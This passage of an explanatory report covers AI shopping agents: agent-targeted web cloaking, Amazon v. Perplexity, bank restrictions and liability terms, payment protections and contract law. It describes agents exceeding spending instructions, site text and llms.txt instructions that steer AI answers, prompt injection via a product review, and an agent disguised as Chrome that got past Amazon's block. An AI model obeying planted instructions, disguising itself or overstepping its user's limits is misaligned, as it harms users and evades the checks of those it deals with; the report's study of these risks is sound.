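*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* concludes that declaring has little downside for companies with their own published addresses and a large one for everyone else. That is too strong for a small operator whose agent honestly gives its own, unfamiliar name. The closest comparison in the study is the unknown bot, which only 5.7% of sites refused. An agent built with a standard download tool would be refused much more often, by 23.1% of sites, if it kept the tool's name. An honest small operator's risk of refusal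 therefore depends a lot on which name its agent gives.

### Pages written for AI readers

Websites refused declared agents much more often than they altered pages for them, and most of the alterations were harmless. Many sites send a shorter or simpler page to any visitor that isn't a browser. The share of sites that altered pages was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher for AI names than for the unknown bot.

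The researchers also read the added text by hand and found passages on four sites that were addressed to AI systems and never sent to ordinary visitors. Two sites offered documentation for coding agents, and one had an introduction for AI readers. The fourth was a large news publisher, apparently *TIME*, since the study cites two reports from the summer of 2026 about *TIME* serving advertisements to AI agents. On all three pages the researchers opened there, every visitor using an AI name received a bank's sponsored text. People using a browser and the visitor posing as Google's crawler did not receive it.

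An agent could pass on this text as if it were the publisher's own reporting, and its user would find nothing suspicious if she opened the article to check. The sponsored text was at least marked as advertising, so a well-designed agent could have recognised it and told her.

Four sites out of 4,705 is very few, but the true number may be higher. A site could show its special page only to agents that prove who they are, and the researchers could not pose as such an agent. They also looked only for text, so they would have missed a changed image. A dishonest site has good reason to hide its special page, and Zychlinski has shown that such a page can mislead an agent.

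Sites more often address AI systems openly. About 17% of the domains that served an ordinary page publish llms.txt, a public file that describes the site for AI readers. About 70 sites also use the file to instruct AI systems to describe the site in a certain way, prefer its pages over other sources, or recommend its products.

Such instructions have a modest effect. An AI model wrote 118 questions that a user might ask about these sites, and six other models answered them, with and without the instruction in the file. With it, 56.9% of the answers matched the site owner's wishes, compared with 50.0% without it. The rate without it may have been that high because the site's home page made the same points. Warning the models that text from websites is untrusted lowered both figures but left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 percentage points.

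The six models were all open, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may respond differently. If they respond the same way, a headphone shop that asks AI readers to recommend its brand would get about seven more favourable answers in every 100.

### Whether agents see different prices

A shop could also charge agents more if it expects them to accept any price within their budget, as some agents did in the test markets. Or it could offer them a discount, since an agent that compares 50 shops will rarely choose an expensive one.

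*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* can't show whether either of these happens. The researchers counted a page as altered only if a noticeable part of the text changed or at least several words were new. If a shop raised the price of Maya's headphones from $189 to $199 on a long page, the change would probably be too small to count. They also skipped shopping carts, where fees and personal discounts often appear.

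About 7.5% of shops and 8.4% of travel sites (roughly seven sites) altered their pages, higher rates than for most other types of site. Different prices would matter most on these sites, but the study does not separate price changes from other alterations.

Researchers could use the same paired visits to test for agent-specific prices by comparing the prices on product pages and in carts. They would need to repeat the visits many times, because airlines and large shops change prices throughout the day. They would also need to vary whether the agent proves its identity, since a shop might show different prices only to agents it recognises.

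Maya can make a rough check herself by opening the product page before she approves the purchase. Her agent could do it for her by loading the page a second time as an ordinary browser, a method *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* recommends for answer engines. But the agent would have to hide that it is an agent, which some shops forbid.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's terms of use require AI agents to identify themselves, and the company went to court over one that didn't, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. A customer can tell this agent to find and buy something on Amazon, and it does so inside her account.

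Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that by November 2024, before it released Comet, Perplexity had started buying from Amazon for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. This could make returns difficult for customers, and Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked the agent, and Kaba wrote that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity changed the agent's User-Agent string on purpose.

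Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering customers' private accounts without Amazon's permission, and that the customers' permission was not enough. It also argued that an agent that navigates a shop by itself does far more than a browser that displays pages. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's earlier legal threats bullying. In court, Perplexity compared its Comet browser to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers.

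Amazon won at first, when a district judge ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agent out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case went on. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, an AI agent that keeps entering user accounts after a website prohibits it may break the law, even with the user's permission. The order never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold about a week later.

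On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to people and companies that access a computer, and that Comet's agent is a tool. The customer's own browser requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the customer's computer and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon's servers. So the customer accesses Amazon, with Perplexity's help.

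Smith added that the law is mainly criminal, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have made customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. He also thought that keeping the agent out would restrict consumer choice.

The ruling for Perplexity was narrow. The court did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself or whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. An agent that runs on its operator's servers might fare worse under the same law, because in that case the operator's computers do contact the shop.

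Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because the court limited its ruling to the facts it had been given. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

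Amazon has also acted without waiting for a court. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the service. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment details. Amazon still recognised Muse, so a shop with enough resources can block an agent that doesn't declare itself.

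### Why shops turn agents away

Security is the most serious of Amazon's reasons. Kaba cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to planted instructions and had followed a phishing email to a fake banking site. An agent logged in to a customer's account could do real damage if somebody tricked it. But Smith found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also said it had fixed the problems. The danger is real for AI agents in general, but Amazon did not show that Comet had harmed its customers.

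Even a real danger would not necessarily justify refusing every agent, since a shop that knows a customer is using one can ask her to confirm unusual orders. This is a good argument for making agents identify themselves, because the shop can't apply extra checks to agents it mistakes for people.

Some shops worry about the load from agents that open hundreds of pages. Amazon didn't complain about load in its letter about Comet. It mentioned the cost of tracing and blocking the agent, which the district judge accepted was much more than $5,000, but Amazon would have avoided most of this cost by letting Comet in. Where load is a problem, a shop can limit how fast agents open pages or charge them for access, and only needs to refuse those that ignore the limits.

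Advertising gives Amazon a commercial reason to keep agents out. Brands pay to appear near the top of its search results, and software may skip those listings or load them without any human seeing them. RetailWire reports Amazon's complaint that it has to detect visits by agents and remove them before it bills advertisers. The complaint seems fair, since a headphone maker shouldn't pay to advertise to a program. But this is another reason for agents to identify themselves, because Amazon could easily exclude visits by declared agents when it bills advertisers.

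According to Mondaq, Perplexity says Amazon sued to protect its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. Maya has no duty to look at advertisements, and she may use an agent precisely to avoid them. But advertising helps pay for Amazon's shop. If agents took away most of that income, Amazon might charge sellers or customers more, and Maya might eventually pay higher prices.

Amazon also says that agents shop badly. Kaba complained that Comet might not choose the best price and did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Agents did often make bad purchases in Visa's tests, and returns cost shops money. But customers who choose an agent can also stop using it, and Smith was unsure how they would divide the blame for a worse experience between the agent and Amazon.

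### The customer's choice of tools

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compares them to browsers, which don't need a shop's consent. Comet resembles a browser in that it runs on the customer's computer and acts on her instructions. But it also resembles a delivery app, because it sends pictures of her Amazon pages to Perplexity, which decides what to click next and can have interests of its own.

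The delivery comparison fits Perplexity's earlier service, which placed orders through its own Amazon accounts, better than it fits Comet. A restaurant that receives an order from an app may not know who the customer is and may get the blame if the food arrives cold. With Comet, Amazon still has Maya's account, address and card, and can contact her if something goes wrong. This strengthens her claim to choose her own tool.

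It does not give Maya's agent a right to pretend to be a person. Amazon has good uses for the information, and Maya loses nothing by giving it if Amazon then lets her agent shop, but Amazon often doesn't. Modern Retail (2025) reported that by November 2025 Amazon's robots.txt disallowed ChatGPT's page fetcher by name. According to a headline in TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents. The User-Agent string that Amazon wanted from Comet would have let Amazon block Comet too. Perplexity therefore had little reason to expect Amazon to let its agent shop if the agent identified itself.

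Amazon also sells its own AI shopping tools, so each rival agent it refuses leaves its customers with fewer alternatives to them. That makes its refusals harder to defend than those of a small shop. Maya's agent can go elsewhere if one headphone shop turns it away, and most of the loss falls on that shop. But if Amazon turns the agent away, she may have to choose between using it and having access to a large part of what is for sale online.

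A fairer rule would require agents to identify themselves and require the largest shops to admit those that do so and meet published security standards. Zhang and Xu propose a similar rule for certified agents. Amazon could still refuse an agent that stored passwords carelessly or ignored its rate limits, but it couldn't refuse one merely for skipping advertisements. Deciding who sets the standards would be hard, because a shop that writes its own can make them impossible for a rival to meet.

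## Banks, card networks and losses from agent payments

Maya's agent can pay for the headphones with her card, and the shop then sends a request through a card network to her bank. The agent could also log in to her bank account with her password and send the money itself. In autumn 2026 the largest US banks tried to stop outside agents from logging in. Several then changed their terms so that customers are responsible for any agent that logs in anyway.

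### October's bans and November's terms

On 22 September, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, New Zealand's ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published principles for shopping agents. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were enthusiastic about agents but the technology was moving faster than consumer protection. They warned that agents might type card details straight into websites, or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They planned to discuss proposals with policymakers, including a requirement to disclose when an AI agent is involved in a transaction.

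Three weeks later JPMorgan Chase went much further. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *You don't want rogue agents*). He said letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson described a narrower policy. The bank turns away agents it detects using customers' login details, but it supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass account information to other services with the customer's permission.

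Other firms took similar positions within days. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America limited agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, and that the banks still let authorised services read balances.

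There is little public evidence of harm from customers' own agents. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customer accounts and seemed to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. Hong mentions a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. The campaign is a good reason for banks to improve their defences, but it is weak evidence of what Maya's agent would do in her account.

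A bank can't expect to detect every agent. In November Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that covers the agents it misses. Citi first cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives one her login details anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it contradicts her instructions. If the details leak, Citi will treat a stranger's use of them the same way. The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent had permission.

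Citi's agreement already barred customers from sharing their passwords and allowed the bank to treat any instruction given with their login details as if they had signed it. The new section makes clear that these terms apply to agents and explains what happens after a leak.

Other banks made similar changes. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens warned customers by email that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is worded more cautiously. From 24 November, the bank "may" treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

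Citi's new section covers agents that use its website or app. An agent that only pays a shop by card, as ChatGPT Wallet does, seems to fall outside it. The card rules therefore mostly govern Maya's headphone purchase, unless she gives her agent her bank password.

### Deposits that earn nothing

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while some other accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year but could earn $400 at 4%. Many people never move their money, but an agent could do it for them every day.

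According to estimates by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reported by Albu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. This is an upper estimate of the loss at a 3% rate, because businesses and households need to keep some of this money at hand and not every customer will use an agent. A fifth of that would still be more than $9 billion a year.

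US lenders themselves raised this danger with regulators. JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping idle cash, Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS. If the bank allows automatic transfers only through its own software, it can choose where customers' money goes.

The security concern is still real, because a password gives an agent access to far more than one purchase requires, and a bank that sees only the password can't limit what the agent does with it. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, though officials also thought the law on authorising agents might need clarification.

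A bank can deal with the security problem without shutting agents out. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants could analyse portfolios and set up trades, but customers had to approve them, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. If American banks offered similarly limited access but still refused transfers to a rival's savings account, even when the customer had personally approved them, a commercial motive would look much more likely.

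### Debit cards and the word "person"

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit card payments and most other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days of receiving the relevant bank statement.

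These limits protect Maya only if the payment was unauthorised, meaning that it was "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" (quoted in Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*) and that she received no benefit from it. A payment doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop that person's access. If Maya lends her brother her debit card for a $200 purchase and he spends $350, the bank doesn't have to refund her.

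Lawyers disagree about whether the same is true of an AI agent. Goodwin considers the question largely settled, because a customer who hands her login details to a third party is responsible for what follows, whether that party is human or AI. Klungness and colleagues call it unresolved. The official interpretation of Regulation E gives relatives and co-workers as examples of people with access, as 송 notes, and does not mention AI agents.

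Maya would defeat her own claim if she argued that she never gave her card to a "person" because her agent is software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which seems to support her argument, but a payment is unauthorised only if a *person* other than Maya initiated it. If her agent is a tool, she made the payment herself. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated Comet's agent as a tool, although it was interpreting a different law.

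She could say instead that the company running the agent is the person who initiated the payment, since an organisation counts as a person. But she gave that company access to her card, so the exception for people with access would apply to it too. A court that wanted to protect consumers might find a way around this, and regulators could change the interpretation. On the current wording, though, Goodwin probably has the better argument when an agent simply overspends.

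Maya can at least limit the damage by telling the bank as soon as she notices a problem, because any payments the agent makes after that count as unauthorised. This protection works better against a dishonest relative than against software, which may repeat a mistaken order ten times before she looks at her phone.

### Credit cards and business transfers

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card charge counts as authorized if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Maya's agent has actual authority to spend up to $200, and implied authority for whatever that instruction naturally includes, perhaps a small delivery charge. Apparent authority depends on what Maya's conduct leads the shop to believe. If she lets an agent present her card and the shop can't know about the $200 limit, the shop can reasonably think she authorized a $350 order.

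Goodwin thinks this broad standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. If so, the $50 cap on a cardholder's losses would not apply. It also wouldn't apply if Maya kept the headphones, because under Regulation Z, as under Regulation E, a payment isn't unauthorised if the cardholder benefits from it.

But if she paid by credit card, she can also seek a refund by disputing a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. She can't dispute the charge just because she is disappointed with the quality of headphones she has accepted, so if she doesn't want them, she should refuse or return them promptly.

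The shop usually pays if the dispute succeeds. Goodwin expects some customers to claim a problem with acceptance or delivery when they only dislike what their agent chose. A shop with too many disputed payments may also face penalties or lose its card processor.

Card networks go beyond these legal rules. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by a trade group for US retail banks, points out that all the major networks voluntarily free cardholders from liability for unauthorised payments and give them extra rights to dispute purchases. Wells Fargo, for example, promises not to hold customers responsible for unauthorised debit or credit card transactions that they report promptly. But this promise also covers only unauthorised transactions, so it may not help Maya, who allowed the agent to use her card.

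Companies have much less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in similar form, governs business payment orders and all wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password followed by a code sent to a phone. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if nobody at the company authorised it. The company is not bound if it can prove that the intruder did not get in through the company's staff, agents or systems.

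A company that gives its purchasing agent both the password and access to the codes takes a considerable risk. The bank believes that two separate checks protect the account, but a single hijacked agent can pass both. Citi's customers also agree that its procedures are reasonable for them and do not look for errors in the content of instructions. If a company's agent orders a transfer of $35,000 instead of $3,500, the payment is harder to reverse because it passed the security check.

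### How far a bank's terms can go

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements in which consumers waive the rights it gives them, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. Under the official interpretation, a bank also can't increase a customer's liability because she was careless, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. If Citi's contract defined "authorised" differently from Regulation E, a court would apply the regulation's definition.

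If an agent misunderstands Maya or exceeds her limit, she probably bears the loss under both Citi's definition and the legal one, because she gave the agent access. Citi's sentence about such errors also makes an exception for applicable law.

Its sentence about leaked login details contains no such exception and is much harder to defend. If a criminal steals Maya's password from the company that runs her agent, the criminal is a person other than Maya, has no authority from her, and did not get the password from her. Calling his payments authorised would remove the protection the act was written to provide. Citi could argue that the leak followed from her decision to share the password, but that comes close to making her liable for carelessness.

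송 cites reporting that no court or regulator appears to have tested terms like these in a dispute over an emptied account. Even an unenforceable term could save a bank money, because customers who think it is binding won't ask for a refund. The act protects only consumers, so Citi's business customers can't use it to avoid the responsibility they accept for unauthorised access by third parties who use their login details.

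### What a signed mandate records

All these disputes would be easier if the bank knew what Maya had allowed. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) puts it. Signed mandates are meant to fill this gap. The clearest example is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025. Maya's purchase would work roughly like this:

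1. **Setting the limit.** Maya's phone shows her the instruction in a fixed form, such as "wireless headphones, at most $200, before Friday". She approves it with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone signs it with a private key. The result is an "intent mandate".
2. **Fixing the price.** Her agent chooses a pair. The shop signs a basket that lists the exact headphones and the total, so it can't change them later.
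3. **Approving the basket.** If Maya is available, she sees the basket and signs it too, which creates a "cart mandate". If she has let the agent buy without her, the agent relies on the intent mandate.
4. **Telling the bank.** A separate "payment mandate" goes with the payment request. It can tell the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether Maya was present.

If the agent changes the $200 limit to $350 after Maya has signed it, the signature no longer matches. But a valid signature on a $200 limit does not by itself stop a $350 payment. The shop, the payment company or the bank also has to compare the payment with the limit before the money moves.

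In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to the merchant using the same method as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a stand-in number issued for one agent.

| Scheme | What carries the proof | Who can check it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Maya's signed limit or signed basket | The shop and the payment companies | Whether she allowed this purchase at this price |
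| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signature on its web requests | The shop, or the company that protects its website | Whether the visitor was an agent that Visa had approved |
| Agent Pay | A stand-in card number tied to one agent | Mastercard and the cardholder's bank | Which agent paid, and whether it broke a limit attached to the number |

The schemes can work together. The shop could use Visa's protocol to decide whether to let the agent in, and an AP2 mandate to check the price.

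Visa also requires companies whose agents make payments to register, enforce limits that reflect what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction, according to Goodwin. Following these rules probably protects a company from fines by the network, but Maya can still claim that the agent broke its contract with her.

A mandate is weaker evidence when its wording is vague. It can prove that Maya wrote "at most $200", but not what she meant by "a good pair". Goodwin advises agent providers to record what the customer reviewed, when, and under what conditions, because a voice command or a ticked box is not enough. Klungness and colleagues add that neither courts nor regulators have tested AP2's mandates as evidence.

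### $350 for headphones with a $200 limit

Suppose Maya's agent pays an honest shop $350 for headphones and the shop delivers what the agent ordered, but Maya doesn't want them at that price. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under US rules if the shop doesn't offer an ordinary refund.

| Evidence of the $200 limit | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | Maya | Maya if she keeps the headphones, perhaps the shop if she refuses them |
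| A mandate that only the agent's provider holds | Maya at first, with a good claim against the provider | The same as without a mandate, but with a good claim against the provider |
| A mandate that the shop saw and ignored | Maya at first, with a good claim against the shop | Probably the shop |
| A limit that the bank or network enforces | Nobody, because the payment fails | Nobody, because the payment fails |

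With a debit card and no mandate, Maya will struggle to make the bank pay, because she gave the agent her card and it then exceeded her instructions. She has the headphones, so her loss is less than the $350 she paid. If they are worth $200 to her, she has lost $150. She can ask the agent's provider for this money, but she will have to show what she told the agent, and the provider may hold the only record of the conversation.

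A mandate held by the provider solves this problem of proof, but it helps her little against the bank, because Regulation E's exception applies even when everyone agrees that the person with access ignored her instructions. She might do better if she had given the agent only a stand-in number valid up to $200 instead of her card number, because she could argue that she never gave it any means of paying $350, although a stand-in number that worked properly would have stopped the payment.

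With a credit card, the shop's knowledge matters more. If the shop never saw Maya's limit, it can say that the agent appeared to have her permission. If it received a mandate for $200 and still charged $350, it can't reasonably claim to have been misled. Maya would then have a strong argument that the payment was unauthorised, provided she sends the headphones back.

She can also refuse the headphones and dispute the charge on the grounds that she did not accept the goods. The outcome is uncertain, since her agent accepted the price and the shop delivered what it promised. If she wins and the shop can resell the opened box for only $280, it loses $70 plus postage and any dispute fee. To avoid this, shops can check the mandate themselves or offer refunds on agents' orders.

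The mandate could also hurt Maya. If she had approved a $400 limit without reading it, her signature would be good evidence against her, even if she had told the agent in the chat to spend no more than $200.

American Express's agent payment scheme, ACE, may also help Maya. It launched in April 2026 with the first agent purchase protection from a card network, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it can promise this protection more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which rely on thousands of banks to issue theirs. How much it would help Maya depends on whether it covers every agent or only registered ones, and whether a bad choice by the agent within her budget counts as an error.

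### If somebody hijacked the agent

A criminal might have made the $350 payment. Suppose first that he steals Maya's debit card number from the agent's provider and buys himself headphones. She did not give him her card, and she gets no benefit from the purchase. Under Regulation E, she should lose at most $50 if she reports the theft promptly, and the network's zero-liability promise should cover that $50. With a credit card, her loss is also at most $50. Her mandate helps her as evidence that she asked for something else.

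A payment caused by prompt injection is harder to classify, and a court could reasonably find it authorised or unauthorised. Suppose an instruction planted in a product review makes Maya's agent pay $350 to a fake shop, which sends nothing. Her bank can argue that she authorised the payment because the agent used the card she gave it. She can answer that the criminal initiated it. Regulation E treats payments as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card through fraud, but this criminal never obtained the card and only influenced the software that held it.

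If Maya paid by credit card, she may be able to avoid this argument, because she can dispute the charge on the ground that the shop delivered nothing. The card networks' dispute rules may give her a similar right if she paid by debit card. She would be much worse off if she had paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower prices may choose new payment methods with fewer protections. If Maya's agent used one to save her $5, she could lose the right to recover $350. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E has not been extended to payments made entirely in cryptocurrency.

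If the bank or network enforces Maya's mandate, the hijacker can't get $350, but he could still make the agent pay $199 to his fake shop. That payment would be within her limit, and her signature would make the fraud look like an ordinary purchase. To prevent this, the mandate would also have to restrict which shops the agent can use, or Maya would have to approve the final basket.

### Britain and the European Union

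European rules protect customers better when their agents overspend. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of a loss from a stolen card or password, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank's record that somebody used her card does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. Britain has kept similar rules, with a limit of £35.

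Online payments in the EU also usually require strong customer authentication, such as a code plus a fingerprint, tied to the exact amount and the recipient, so an approval for €200 can't be used to pay €350. This protects customers well when they approve each purchase, but it doesn't suit agents that buy while their owners are asleep. Those purchases need an exemption or a standing arrangement with the shop. A customer who agreed to a card payment without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A signed limit of €200 would be useful evidence of what she expected.

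European banks must let licensed payment services start payments at a customer's request, and can refuse only for justified reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. An AI company without a licence has no right to this access, but it could get a licence or work with a company that has one.

Neither system has special rules for payments by AI agents. In March 2026 the UK's competition authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by agents, according to the Payments Association. The British Treasury is reviewing the authentication rules, and the Association expects policy statements from the financial regulator in 2027 or 2028.

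### Who should pay

Banks argue that they can't verify an instruction they never saw. If Maya types a limit into a chat with another company's software, her bank has no access to the conversation. Making it refund every purchase she disputes would reward customers who change their minds. Banks also expect to receive complaints about other companies' mistakes, because customers usually turn to their bank when a payment goes wrong. But these arguments justify very little of Citi's rule on leaked passwords. A bank can look for signs that a stranger is using an account, and it already does so for customers who have no agent.

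Merchants can argue that they supplied what a customer's agent ordered at the advertised price. In a Payments Association survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers, 58% believed that agents had already made purchases on their sites, though many could not confirm it, and 41% felt very confident about the rules on liability. It is fair to charge merchants for a loss if they ignored a limit on the agent, but not if they never received the limit.

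The main concern for consumers is that they will bear losses they can neither foresee nor prevent, and a loss of $150, for example, is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long argued that banks should bear more of the losses when criminals trick customers into sending money. The same reasoning would apply when criminals trick a customer's agent. Even the Consumer Bankers Association acknowledges that limits on liability gave people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Without such limits on agent payments, careful customers may decide not to use agents.

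According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney proposed another answer at a banking conference in November: AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This fits the principle that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for it. Covering these losses may not be very expensive. If, hypothetically, one order in 1,000 overspent by $150, compensation would cost the provider an average of 15 cents per order, and it could reduce that by fixing the software.

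The proposal works best for limits recorded in a mandate. Without a record, a customer who regrets a $350 purchase could claim she had said $200. It also works poorly for matters of taste. A provider could reasonably refuse to pay if Maya had approved the basket herself. It is less clear who should pay when an agent is hijacked, but a provider that leaves an agent open to known tricks has a weak case for passing the loss to its customers.

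Maya would still need an easy way to collect. The Consumer Bankers Association doubts that new laws will come soon, and suggests private network rules that bind AI developers as well as banks and merchants. Such rules could put the attorney's idea into practice. Maya's bank would compare the payment with her mandate and refund the $150, and the network would then charge the agent's provider, much as it now charges shops for disputed purchases. Visa already requires these providers to register, so it could make accepting such charges a condition of registration and ask smaller providers for a deposit.

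Such a system would not cover an agent that Maya runs on her own computer, or one that logs in to her bank with her password without joining any network, because there would be no registered provider to charge. That gives banks a better reason to refuse such agents than a general fear of "rogue" ones, but only if customers can get access for agents whose providers accept the losses.

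## Contract law when a machine makes the deal

Contract law determines whether Maya owed the shop the money, which is a separate question from whether payment rules let her recover it from her bank. It also limits what the shop may do once it knows its customer is software, because someone who knows that the other side has made a serious mistake can't always hold them to the deal.

### Deals that nobody reads

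In the United States, programs acting for two parties can form a binding contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms. This rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model for state laws, which calls such programs "electronic agents" and also allows a contract between a program and a person. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* follows the model almost word for word. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate commerce, including in New York.

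A machine can't intend to make a contract, but under the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from its programming and use. If a firm's computer orders goods whenever stock runs low, each order is the firm's own, as if an employee had typed it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 that also covers AI systems whose output is hard to predict. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Three of its articles matter most here:

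- **Article 5:** A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it.
- **Article 7:** An automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This is true even if the result was unexpected.
- **Article 8 (optional):** One party can't rely on an action by the other's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it, and the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it.

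The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt it. Article 8 is optional because the drafters felt that existing law could deal with unexpected results and that a special rule might interfere with that law.

Under article 7, an order from Maya's agent would normally count as Maya's, even if an AI company runs the software. The guide suggests identifying the user by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Maya might have a claim against the AI company, but the Model Law leaves that to other rules.

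American agency law supports the same conclusion. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, praises an article by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott argues that an AI agent is a tool, not the legal agent of its developer or user. This can leave Maya with less protection. A human assistant's $350 order would not bind her if he had no authority to spend that much and she had given the shop no reason to think he did. But an order placed by a tool is her own, so she would need another legal ground to get out of it.

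### When a mistake undoes a contract

The doctrine of mistake is the usual way out of an unintended deal, but it is narrow. Courts generally judge an agreement by what each side's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person. Otherwise, anyone could escape a bad deal by claiming to have meant something else. But a buyer who knows the seller typed the wrong price has not been misled by it, so he has a weak claim to buy at that price.

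In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case from 2005, a website offered printers worth S$3,854 each for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The buyers knew the price was a mistake, so the court held that they had no contract.

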